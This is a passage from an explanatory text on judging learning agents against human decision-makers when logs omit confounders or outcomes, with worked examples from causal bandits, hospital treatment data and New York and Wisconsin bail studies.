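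The patient's appearance is a *confounder*, meaning something that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. None of the earlier checks would reveal it. Half the patients took each treatment, so overlap looks good, and the effective sample size is 500. Weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimation all give the same wrong answer because they use only recorded facts. A larger log would make that answer more precise without correcting the error.

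The log shows the average reward among patients for whom the doctors chose a treatment, written E[r | a], but the evaluator needs the average reward if everyone were assigned that treatment, written E[r | do(a)]. The first average is 58% for A and 70% for B, while the second is 70% for A and 55% for B. The two averages differ because 80% of the patients on A look ill, compared with half of all patients. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that a log generally can't determine the second average without further assumptions or other data.

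Hospital records show signs of this problem. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) studied mechanical ventilation in three intensive-care databases. After they adjusted for age, sex, recorded severity and vital signs, ventilation still appeared to increase deaths among patients who received it. They consider this a near-certain sign of hidden confounders, since doctors usually ventilate patients for a good reason. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because sicker patients receive more of it.

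The bias can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe doctors who give an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who would have recovered without it.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

The main example in that paper is a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Together, these two facts determine which machine a gambler picks, though the gamblers don't know it. The casino does know, and sets the chance of winning accordingly:

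| Situation (each equally likely) | M1 | M2 | Gambler picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 10% | 50% | M1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | M2 |
| Drunk, lights off | 40% | 20% | M2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | M1 |

Gamblers who choose freely win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time in the four situations, or 15% on average. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and state inspectors check this by sending gamblers to machines at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, so the casino passes the inspection. A gambler who always went against their inclination would win 45% of the time.

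For an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores these inclinations, both machines win 30% of the time, so its pseudo-regret is zero whichever it plays. Yet it averages 0.15 fewer wins per round than it could, or 150 fewer over 1,000 rounds. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated this and measured regret against the best choice given who is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. By that standard, ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150.47.

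The loss can be larger with other payouts. If the machine a gambler is inclined to pick never pays and the other always does, ignoring inclinations wins half the time and going against them wins every time. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues give the same loss, 0.5 per round, for algorithms that ignore intentions.

The machine that looks better in the log can differ from the one that looks better in the experiment, and another rule can do better than always playing either machine. In the paper's second example, gamblers who choose freely win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, so M1 looks better in the log. When gamblers are assigned at random, they win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2, so M2 looks better in the experiment. If each gambler instead plays the machine they were not inclined to choose, they win 45% of the time.

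### When people's inclinations are right

If we swap the two machines' payouts in every situation in the first casino, gamblers who follow their inclinations win 45% of the time, and those who go against them win 15%. Each machine still pays out 30% of the time under random assignment, so the ordinary agent still has zero regret by its own standard, but people now beat it by 0.15 per round.

Over 1,000 rounds, the best single machine wins 300 times on average. The agent's regret against it is 0 and the people's is −150, so the agent's excess regret over the people is 150. The people's regret is negative because they act on information that isn't used in choosing the best single machine. The agent can't tell from its own results which casino it is in, because it wins 30% of the time on both machines in either casino.

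Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that even the best rule from a large, perfectly run randomized trial can do worse than human experts who have information the trial didn't record, such as what doctors see and hear in the consulting room. More or better experiments of the usual kind therefore don't solve the problem of unrecorded information.

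As with recorded contexts, the optimum depends on what information the comparator can use. In either casino, the ordinary agent has a regret of 0 against the best machine and 150 against the best rule that uses each gambler's inclination. Knowing the inclination happens to be as good as knowing who is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. In general, the inclination gives only partial information about such facts. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) defines the ideal decision as one that uses both the recorded facts and everything the person knows.

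### Treating the person's intention as context

An agent can benefit from what people know without learning what it is. Someone records what the person is about to do, and the agent treats that intention as part of the context. If h is the person's intended action and r(a) is the reward that action a would bring, the agent chooses

a = the action with the largest E[r(a) | x, h].

In the original casino, the agent would learn to send every gambler to the machine they didn't pick. With the payouts swapped, it would learn to let them play the one they picked. The best rule of this kind is at least as good as the person, because it could always follow h, and at least as good as any rule based only on recorded facts, because it could also ignore h.

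Knowing the intention improves on the recorded facts only if the best action sometimes depends on it. In the clinic, A would cure 58% of the patients for whom the doctor intended A, while B would cure 40%. Among those for whom the doctor intended B, A would cure 82% and B 70%. The best rule is still to give everyone A, even though hidden information made the log badly misleading.

The log already shows what happens when people do what they intended. What it lacks is the outcome when someone overrules them. If there are only two actions, an ordinary randomized trial can supply the missing figure. Half the gamblers pick M1 and win 15% of the time, while everyone assigned to M1 wins 30%. If q is the chance that those who would have picked M2 win on M1, then

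0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

so q is 0.45. This works only if the log and the trial cover the same kind of people. With three or more actions, the equation has too many unknowns.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a more general method, a trial that records each person's intended action, then assigns an action at random and estimates the average reward for every combination of intended and assigned action. They also adapt UCB by running a separate copy for each intention. With K actions, the adapted algorithm's regret against the best rule that uses intentions is at most proportional to K√(T ln T). This is about √K times the corresponding limit for ordinary UCB, or 1.4 times with two actions, but ordinary UCB can have linear regret against this stronger comparator.

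The log can speed up learning. In the casino simulations, a version of Thompson sampling that used intentions as context had an average regret of 11.03 over 1,000 rounds. Another version also started with the log's figures for gamblers who followed their inclinations and gave extra weight to whichever choice looked better, which reduced the regret to 0.94.

### Why intentions are hard to collect

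People often change their minds before acting, and Bareinboim and colleagues argue that only the final choice counts. The trial therefore has to interrupt people just before they act. Laurendeau and colleagues add that people have little reason to state an intention, or even to form one, if an algorithm makes the decision anyway. Their answers may become less reliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times. An agent trained on intentions that people had thought about carefully could then do badly when people stop giving them much thought.

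Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical, so the necessary data may not exist. They suggest that the agent recommend a treatment and observe whether the patient takes it. The patient's choice partly reveals what they know, but too late to guide the recommendation made to them.

Information missing from the log can also mislead the agent. Suppose rich patients always take a treatment, while poor patients take it only if the agent recommends it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Poor patients score 0 without it and −0.25 with it, and rich patients, who are healthier, score 0.75 with it. If the two groups are equally large and the agent recommends the treatment to everyone, those who take it score 0.25 on average. The only patients who go without it are poor patients to whom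 the agent doesn't recommend it, and they score 0. An agent that compares these averages will keep recommending the treatment even though it harms everyone.

The researchers run three learners side by side. One learns from the results of its recommendations, another from the results of the treatments patients took, and the third only from cases in which patients took the treatment it recommended. A fourth algorithm learns which of the three to use. Because the first learner has the usual guarantee of sublinear regret, the combination has a similar guarantee. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, the combination saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best agent that ignored compliance.

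### Super-policies

Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call the best rule based on recorded facts and the person's intention a *super-policy*. In their example, the best action depends on two facts, each equally likely to be true or false. One is in the records, and the other is known only to the person. The person acts on the hidden fact alone but may misread it. From their formulas, the average rewards are:

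| Person reads the hidden fact correctly | Person alone | Best rule from records | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 80%, the person does worse than the rule but still improves the combination. At 70% or 50%, the intention is too weak a clue to change any decision.

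These figures assume that the super-policy is already known. To learn one from an existing log, Wang and colleagues use two *proxies*, which are recorded variables that partly reflect the hidden information. One has to be related to the person's choice without directly affecting the outcome, and the other has to be related to the outcome without directly affecting the choice. The proxies must also vary enough with the hidden information to capture all of it, a condition called *completeness*. The method also requires overlap, and the person has to state an intention every time anyone uses the policy. Researchers can detect poor overlap in a log, but they can't use the log to confirm that the proxies meet their conditions, because those conditions involve information nobody recorded.

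The researchers tested the method on records of 13,011 deteriorating patients at 48 British hospitals. Doctors had recommended 4,934 of them for intensive care. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after seven days and 0 if not. The super-policy's estimated value was 88.70, compared with 88.18 for a rule based on the recorded age, sex, severity score and number of free beds. That is about five more survivors per 1,000 patients.

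This is weak evidence of a benefit. The difference is not much larger than the standard error of each figure, about 0.3. The researchers also scored both rules with a model fitted to all the data, including the patients set aside for testing. They didn't report a score for the doctors. One proxy was whether the patient was close to cardiac arrest, which doctors would probably have taken into account directly.

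In a second test, on an American intensive-care database, the super-policy did no better than an ordinary one. The researchers could predict the doctors' actions from the recorded facts with over 99% accuracy, and concluded that the actions contained no information beyond those facts. But such accuracy also means that patients with similar records almost never received different treatments, so the data had almost none of the overlap the method needs.

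### Following the person first

Laurendeau and colleagues propose a version for multi-step treatment that requires less of the doctor. The doctor treats the patient as usual until the algorithm determines that taking over would be better. The algorithm then makes the remaining decisions, using the doctor's earlier choices as clues to what the doctor knew. The switch can come at a different time for each patient. The best such rule is at least as good as the doctor alone, since one option is never to switch, and at least as good as the ordinary algorithm, since another is to switch at the start.

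Doctors state their intentions only while they are still making the decisions, so they have a reason to take the question seriously. But finding the best time to switch requires data that most trials don't collect. The researchers use the example of a trial that randomly assigned 630 patients with back pain to a first treatment, and then to a second one three months later. The trial didn't record what the physicians would have recommended, so the researchers combined it with hypothetical records of 1,000 other patients. They write that nobody has yet run a sequential trial that records patients' preferences at each step, so there is still no convincing test with real experts.

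### Recovering what the log left out

A log with missing facts can still help an agent that sees those facts when making its own decisions. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of chemotherapy records that omit patients' social and economic circumstances for privacy reasons. If rewards are a weighted sum of 20 facts and the log contains 15 of them, a large log can reduce the problem from 20 unknown weights per treatment to about five. The agent must also learn how the missing facts relate to the recorded ones among patients who got each treatment, for example by asking doctors what they would do for new patients.

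Plečko and colleagues suggest finding out which facts are missing, so that hospitals can start recording them. Asking doctors to list these facts is difficult, so the researchers would show them pairs of patients. In each pair, only one patient received the treatment, although the records suggest that the untreated patient was at least as sick. Because recorded severity doesn't explain the difference in treatment, a doctor might mention that the treated patient was struggling to breathe. So far, the researchers have tested this only on partly simulated data, with clinical notes in place of doctors' knowledge.

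### How much hidden information would change the conclusion?

If the evaluator can't obtain the missing facts, they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong the influence of those facts would have to be to reverse a conclusion. In the clinic, the estimate from the log was that an agent that always gives B would cure 700 patients, 60 more than the doctors did. B cured 350 of the 500 patients who took it, and the estimate assumes it would have cured the same 70% of the 500 who took A. If it would have cured only 58% of them, the agent would match the doctors' 640 cures. The agent would therefore still cure more patients than the doctors did as long as the assumed 70% is less than 12 percentage points too high.

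A common way to express this limit uses the odds of the doctor's choice. In the log, the odds of getting A are 1 to 1. Suppose hidden information can multiply or divide them by at most Λ. B failed to cure 30% of the patients who took it. If Λ is 1.4, such patients could be up to 1.4 times as common among those who took A, or 42%, so B might have cured only 58% of them. The same reasoning gives these ranges:

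| Largest effect on the odds (Λ) | Cures if everyone got B | Compared with the doctors' 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden information) | 700 | 60 more |
| 1.2 | 670 to 725 | 30 to 85 more |
| 1.4 | 640 to 743 | 0 to 103 more |
| 2 | 550 to 775 | 90 fewer to 135 more |
| No limit | 350 to 850 | 290 fewer to 210 more |

The conclusion could therefore be wrong if hidden information changes the odds by a factor of more than 1.4. In this clinic the factor is 4, because the odds of getting A are 4 to 1 for patients who look ill and 1 to 4 for those who look well.

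A real evaluator doesn't know the true factor but can judge what is plausible by comparing it with the effects of the recorded facts. If a patient's age alone changes the odds by a factor of 2, it would be hard to argue that everything the doctor saw in the room changes them by a factor of less than 1.4.

Estimates for long treatments are more fragile because errors can multiply from step to step. If hidden information changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2 at each step, the weight on a 14-step record could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2^14, or about 13. A small estimated advantage over doctors is unlikely to remain after allowing for errors that large.

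The same caution applies to choosing a policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the example of deciding who should enter a job training program, based on their education and earlier earnings. If people who signed up in the past were more motivated than the records show, the program may look better than it is. An evaluator could calculate the range for each candidate policy and recommend a change only if even the low end is better than current practice.

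## When the person's decision determined which outcomes were seen

Every patient in the clinic's log had an outcome, whichever treatment the doctor chose, but some decisions leave no outcome to record. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge bases this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, such as fail to appear in court. Court records eventually show what a released defendant did, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done.

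Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and here someone's earlier decision selected which outcomes were recorded. A bank has the same problem with loan applicants it turned down, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. Medical statisticians call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if doctors send only selected patients for the definitive test.

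The bail data are missing only what detained defendants would have done if released. For released defendants, we know the result of both actions, because a defendant in jail can't fail to appear. Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released fail to appear. If an algorithm would also have detained 100 of the 800, and 50 of those 100 failed to appear, exactly 70 failures would have remained. But if it would have released 100 of the 200 defendants whom the judges detained, it would have added anywhere from 0 to 100 failures.

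Testing the algorithm's predictions only on released defendants doesn't solve this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such data show only how people behave when a human has already judged them safe.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, propose a method called *contraction*, which takes advantage of the fact that some judges release more people than others. It only ever asks the algorithm to detain more people, which is the kind of change the data can score:

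1. Find the most lenient judge, meaning the one with the highest release rate.
2. Train the algorithm on other cases, then use it to rank the defendants this judge released from riskiest to safest.
3. Detain people from the top of the list until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures among those still free, and compare the total with the stricter judge's.

Suppose two judges hear 1,000 cases each. The strict judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 56 fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 fail to appear. The algorithm picks the 200 riskiest of those 900, and 66 of those 200 are recorded as failing to appear.

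| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 56 |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 108 |
| Lenient judge, then 200 random detentions | 700 | 84 on average |
| Lenient judge, then 200 detentions by the algorithm | 700 | 42 |

The strict judge does much better than chance, and the algorithm does better than the strict judge. Both release 700 people, so if every detention adds the same loss, the losses from detention cancel out and the algorithm's excess regret is −14 failures. The standard error of that difference is about 10, so an evaluator would need many pairs of judges to rule out luck.

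The comparison is fair only if the judges hear similar cases, which near-random assignment ensures. If the lenient judge's defendants were a quarter less likely to fail to appear than the strict judge's, even an algorithm no better than the strict judge would leave about 42 failures instead of 56. The judges also have to differ in leniency, because if they all released 80% of defendants, there would be no stricter judge to compare with.

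Even with ideal assignment, the 42 failures result from a combined policy. The lenient judge chose 100 of the 300 people in jail, perhaps using information that the records lack, and the algorithm chose the other 200. Contraction measures this combination correctly, but the judge may deserve some of the credit for the result.

The method also can't score any policy that releases people the lenient judge detained. Suppose the algorithm also released 900 people, but detained the 100 riskiest people the judge freed and freed the 100 the judge detained. If 40 of the newly detained had failed to appear when the judge freed them, 68 of the judge's 108 recorded failures would remain. The 100 newly freed people could add anywhere from 0 to 100 failures, for a total of 68 to 168, so we can't tell from the log whether the algorithm or the judge did better.

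Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use differences in leniency among real judges to extrapolate to a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. In the example, 8% of released defendants fail to appear when a judge releases 70%, and 12% fail to appear when a judge releases 90%. A straight line through these points gives 14% at full release, or 140 failures. That is 32 more than the 108 under the judge who releases 90%, so the algorithm's total would be 68 + 32 = 100, slightly better than that judge's. But if the true rate at full release were 14.8%, the advantage would disappear.

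*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and notes that researchers have extended the approach to immigration detention.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. The judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the algorithm was compared with judges who had a simple risk score.

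Judges' decisions differed most from the algorithm's predictions for high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the people the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. This doesn't prove the judges were wrong, because they might consider detention so harmful that they accept even this risk. If so, the additional people whom stricter judges detain should mainly be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release.

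To check this, the researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, the judge's leniency appeared unrelated to the defendants' recorded characteristics. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth detained an extra 6.6% of all defendants. Those judges could have drawn all of these extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

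The researchers then applied contraction to the defendants whom the most lenient fifth had released:

| | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detentions, in percentage points | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Judges' reduction in failures to appear | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Algorithm's reduction with as many detentions | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra detentions the algorithm needed to match the judges | 2.8 | 6.3 |

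Unlike these results, the study's best-known figures depend on guesses about detained defendants. They come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision, including releasing people whom judges detained. At the judges' release rate, the algorithm would reduce failures to appear by 24.7%, from about 113 to 85 per 1,000 defendants. Alternatively, it could keep failures at the current level and reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%.

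For each detained defendant whom the algorithm would release, the researchers filled in the failure rate of released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the records contain everything relevant. The researchers point out that the results would be too optimistic if judges had detained people because of something unrecorded, such as gang tattoos.

They therefore tried a much harsher assumption. If the most lenient judges released 70% of people at some level of predicted risk, the researchers kept the predicted failure rate for that 70% and assumed that the other 30% would all fail to appear. The algorithm still achieved 58% of its original reduction in failures, or about 14% fewer failures than the judges. It achieved 44% of its original reduction in detention. Much of the benefit remains because it comes from detaining high-risk people whom the judges released, and whose outcomes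 were therefore observed.

A replication with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties found smaller gains, with 18.8% fewer failures to appear or new arrests at the same release rate. It is weaker evidence because the data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction. All the simulations assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, which only a trial could test.

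### Whether the judges had useful hidden information

Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs that the records omit. Such skill could have explained the contraction results, because the people those judges released would then have been safer than similar-looking people released by stricter judges. To test for it, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict failures among those released by stricter judges. The predictions closely matched the actual rates.

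Another test compared each judge's decisions at different times. A judge who could tell that one day's defendants were safer than their records suggested would release more of them, and fewer would fail to appear than the algorithm predicted. The researchers found no such pattern. But a judge who releases more people out of leniency will also release riskier ones, which could offset the effect of judging risk well.

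One test used an algorithm trained to copy the judges by predicting which defendants they would release, without any data on who failed to appear. With as many extra detentions as the second most lenient fifth of judges, the copy reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for those judges. The copy had only the records, so it should have done worse if judges made good use of what they saw in the courtroom.

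A copy of many judges might benefit from averaging out their individual errors, so the researchers also trained separate copies of single judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. Departing from their usual patterns seems to have made the judges' decisions worse on average, though they may still have had valuable information in some cases.

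### Aims that the score leaves out

An algorithm can also beat a judge on the recorded score because the judge had other aims that the score doesn't measure. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*. Suppose that in the earlier example, the strict judge's 700 released defendants commit 4 violent crimes and the algorithm's 700 commit 6. The algorithm's releases then lead to 14 fewer failures to appear but 2 more violent crimes. If a violent crime counts more than seven times as much as a missed court date, the judge made the better decisions, and the algorithm only appears better because the score measures just one of the judge's aims.

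The researchers checked whether this had happened in New York. They found that releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did, but choosing those with the lowest predicted risk of failing to appear, would also reduce arrests for new crimes by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm that reduces every kind of offense is better no matter how the judge weighs the offenses against each other. These figures again depend on filling in outcomes for detained defendants.

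It is harder to tell whether the algorithm is fair, because although it didn't use race, other facts in the records could stand in for it. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges detained and 90.1% of those the algorithm would detain. When the researchers prevented the algorithm from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage over the judges.

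Equal treatment of equally risky people is a different standard. Arnold and colleagues built a similar algorithm from New York data and used their extrapolation to compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct (failing to appear or being arrested again). At the city's average release rate, the algorithm would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants. Using only released defendants would have understated this gap by 1.2 points. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later used the random assignment of judges to build algorithms that remove the disparity and predict more accurately (*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2024).

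Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which judges may care about for their own sake. They point to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, where judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions. They argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. But judges might also follow official guidelines because they feel obliged to.

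They chose bail because the law gives judges a narrow task. In sentencing, judges also consider retribution, deterrence and remorse, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending better wouldn't necessarily choose better sentences. But even bail involves more than prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that much of the argument over cash bail is about its effects on the defendant, including whether it "punishes the poor". People can lose their jobs because they are detained, and a score based on missed court dates doesn't distinguish more harmful detentions from less harmful ones.

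### What it takes to show a mistake

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that without further assumptions, a researcher who doesn't know what a judge wanted or saw can never conclude that the judge predicted badly, because any pattern of decisions could come from a judge who predicts accurately but has unusual preferences or very informative private knowledge.

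Two assumptions make a test possible. First, the researcher has to name recorded facts that affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's preferences. For example, a record of missed court dates might make the judge expect another missed date, but not change how much the judge minds it. Second, the researcher needs a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released, which the decisions of more lenient judges can provide.

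Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 defendants with clean records and releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. More lenient judges release 95 of every 100 similar defendants, and 11 fail to appear. If the other 5 would all have failed too, the total would be 16 in 100. So at most 10 of the 40 people the first judge detained, or 25%, would have failed to appear. The same judge also releases some people with long records of missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear.

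A judge who predicts risk accurately and applies one threshold releases people below it and detains people above it, even if some of the judge's evidence is missing from the records. No released group would then have a higher average risk than any detained group. Here the released group fails 40% of the time and the detained group would fail at most 25% of the time, so the actual judge has ranked some defendants wrongly.

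*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases. After correcting for the number of tests, it found mistakes by 5 to 8 of the judges (20% to 32%), depending on whether race, age or a felony charge could affect their preferences. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest errors concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk.

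In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm outperformed each of the 25 busiest judges. Rambachan's count of judges who made mistakes is lower partly because it rests on weaker assumptions. According to Rambachan, the earlier comparison implicitly assumes that judges share the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and that their preferences don't depend on the defendant. The new test allows both preferences and private information to differ between judges. Its count is a minimum, so the judges who passed may also have made mistakes.

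The result still depends on the assumption about preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of marital status, which the data don't record. If married defendants were more likely to miss court and judges were more reluctant to detain them, that would undermine the conclusion. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed the conditions under which judges can set bail.

Finding that a judge makes some mistakes doesn't justify automating all of the judge's decisions. Rambachan compared policies by a weighted total of missed court dates and detentions, assuming the worst total possible given the missing outcomes. Automating only the decisions at the extremes, for judges who made mistakes there, never did worse than the judges and improved the total by up to 20%. Automating all decisions made the total up to 25% worse under some weights.

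### Cases that nobody releases

Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Overlap fails completely for defendants who are never released, and an algorithm trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to them.

One approach is to treat the experts' decision as the true outcome wherever experts almost always agree. Researchers tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county learns whether a child needs to leave home only if a call worker decides to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated calls performed poorly on the calls that workers confidently dismissed, and scoring it on the investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem.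 In the real data, treating confident dismissals as true outcomes made little difference, because there were few of them.

This can make a model safer to use, but it can't show that the model is better than the experts. If the experts all share a mistaken belief, the method records it as fact. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to predicting neurological recovery. It uses experts' judgments of whether patients with no observed outcome would have recovered, and scores the model separately on these patients and on those whose outcomes are certain. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on expert opinion.

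Even when some outcomes are missing, researchers can sometimes show that an existing algorithm could be improved. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between two groups in how often they receive each decision. They show that the data are sometimes enough to construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They can estimate the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness exactly only by assuming that, among people with the same records, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones.

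An agent that learns while making decisions also creates selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of person, all of whom have good outcomes. Retraining on those outcomes pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because it gets no results from the people it rejects. The clinic that settled on treatment B had a similar problem. A bail agent could avoid this by occasionally releasing people it would otherwise detain, but each of those releases would risk a missed court date or a new crime.

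## Testing an agent against people on new cases

A log can't show what would have happened if someone else had made the decision. An evaluator who can test the agent on new cases can find out by randomly assigning each case to the agent or a person. In the clinic where doctors gave A mainly to patients who looked ill, the log made B look better. If the doctors had assigned treatments by coin flip, about half the patients on each treatment would have looked ill, and the results would have shown that A was better even if nobody had recorded how the patients looked.

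Assigning by coin flip also guarantees overlap, because every patient can receive either treatment. If the agent acts on live cases, the evaluator can measure its losses while it learns. The test still measures only the agent's excess regret over the human, because the best possible policy remains unknown.

### Four designs

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends first running the system silently, then showing its advice to clinicians, and only later running randomized trials. The table adds a fourth design, for cases that affect one another.

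| Design | Outcomes it reveals | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Results of the person's decisions | Results of the agent's decisions where the two disagree |
| Advice that people may reject | Results of person and agent together | How the agent would do alone |
| Random assignment of cases to agent or person | Results of each on similar cases | Results of using one side for every case, if cases affect one another |
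| Switching by time period | Results of each side handling every case | Effects that last beyond one period |

In silent running, the agent records what it would do with each new case, but nobody acts on those choices. This shows whether the agent works with live data and how often it disagrees with people. Suppose it agrees with the doctor on 800 of 1,000 patients. For the other 200, the clinic sees only the result of the doctor's choice, so the outcome of the agent's choice is missing, as it would be in a log. In tasks such as diagnosis, however, a later test may reveal the right answer whatever the doctor decided. A silent agent also can't learn from the results of its own choices, so its cumulative regret on live cases remains unknown.

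When an agent advises people, the results measure how well they perform together. To learn whether the advice helps, the evaluator needs similar decisions made without it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a variation on this design in field experiments on pricing, the first of which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. They let some of the managers' proposed changes to an algorithm's prices take effect and blocked others, which showed how the algorithm's own prices performed when a manager objected.

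Even with random assignment, a doctor may need to be able to veto a dangerous decision by the agent. The evaluator should keep vetoed cases in the agent's group and report how many there were. Dropping them would remove the cases in which the agent's judgment looked worst.

### The study of advice to judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial of advice to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fixed formula based on age and criminal history, recommends one or the other. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

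The researchers counted two kinds of decision as errors: releasing someone without bail who then commits a new crime, and requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how much advice changes how often that error occurs.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without:

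| | Released without bail | New crime | No new crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Judge with advice | 720 | 130 | 590 |

Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. With advice, the judge releases 30 more of them, so 30 fewer face unnecessary bail. Ten fewer releases are followed by a crime, which makes 40 fewer errors in total. The number of people who would commit no crime is unknown, but it cancels out when the groups are compared, just as the unknown optimum cancels out of excess regret.

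No case in the trial left the decision to the PSA alone, so its errors are harder to calculate. If the PSA would have released someone from whom the judge required bail, the outcome is missing. The researchers therefore calculated the range of possible differences between the PSA and the judge. These are their findings:

| Compared with the judge alone | Releases followed by a new crime | Unnecessary cash bail | All errors, counted equally |
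|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with advice | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| PSA alone | No significant difference | More | Unclear overall, more for non-white defendants |

The study gives differences and ranges because its design can't determine separate error rates for the judge alone, the judge with advice or the PSA. Advice raised the judge's agreement with the PSA by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but didn't measurably improve the decisions. The judge was significantly better than the PSA if an unnecessary bail requirement counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. At lower weights, the data don't show which is better.

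These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. They don't contradict the New York bail study, which tested a different algorithm that mainly predicted missed court dates. The researchers also tried Llama 3, an older language model, on the same facts, and it too would have required more unnecessary bail than the judge. Neither system learned from its decisions during the trial.

### Learning agents and people in the field

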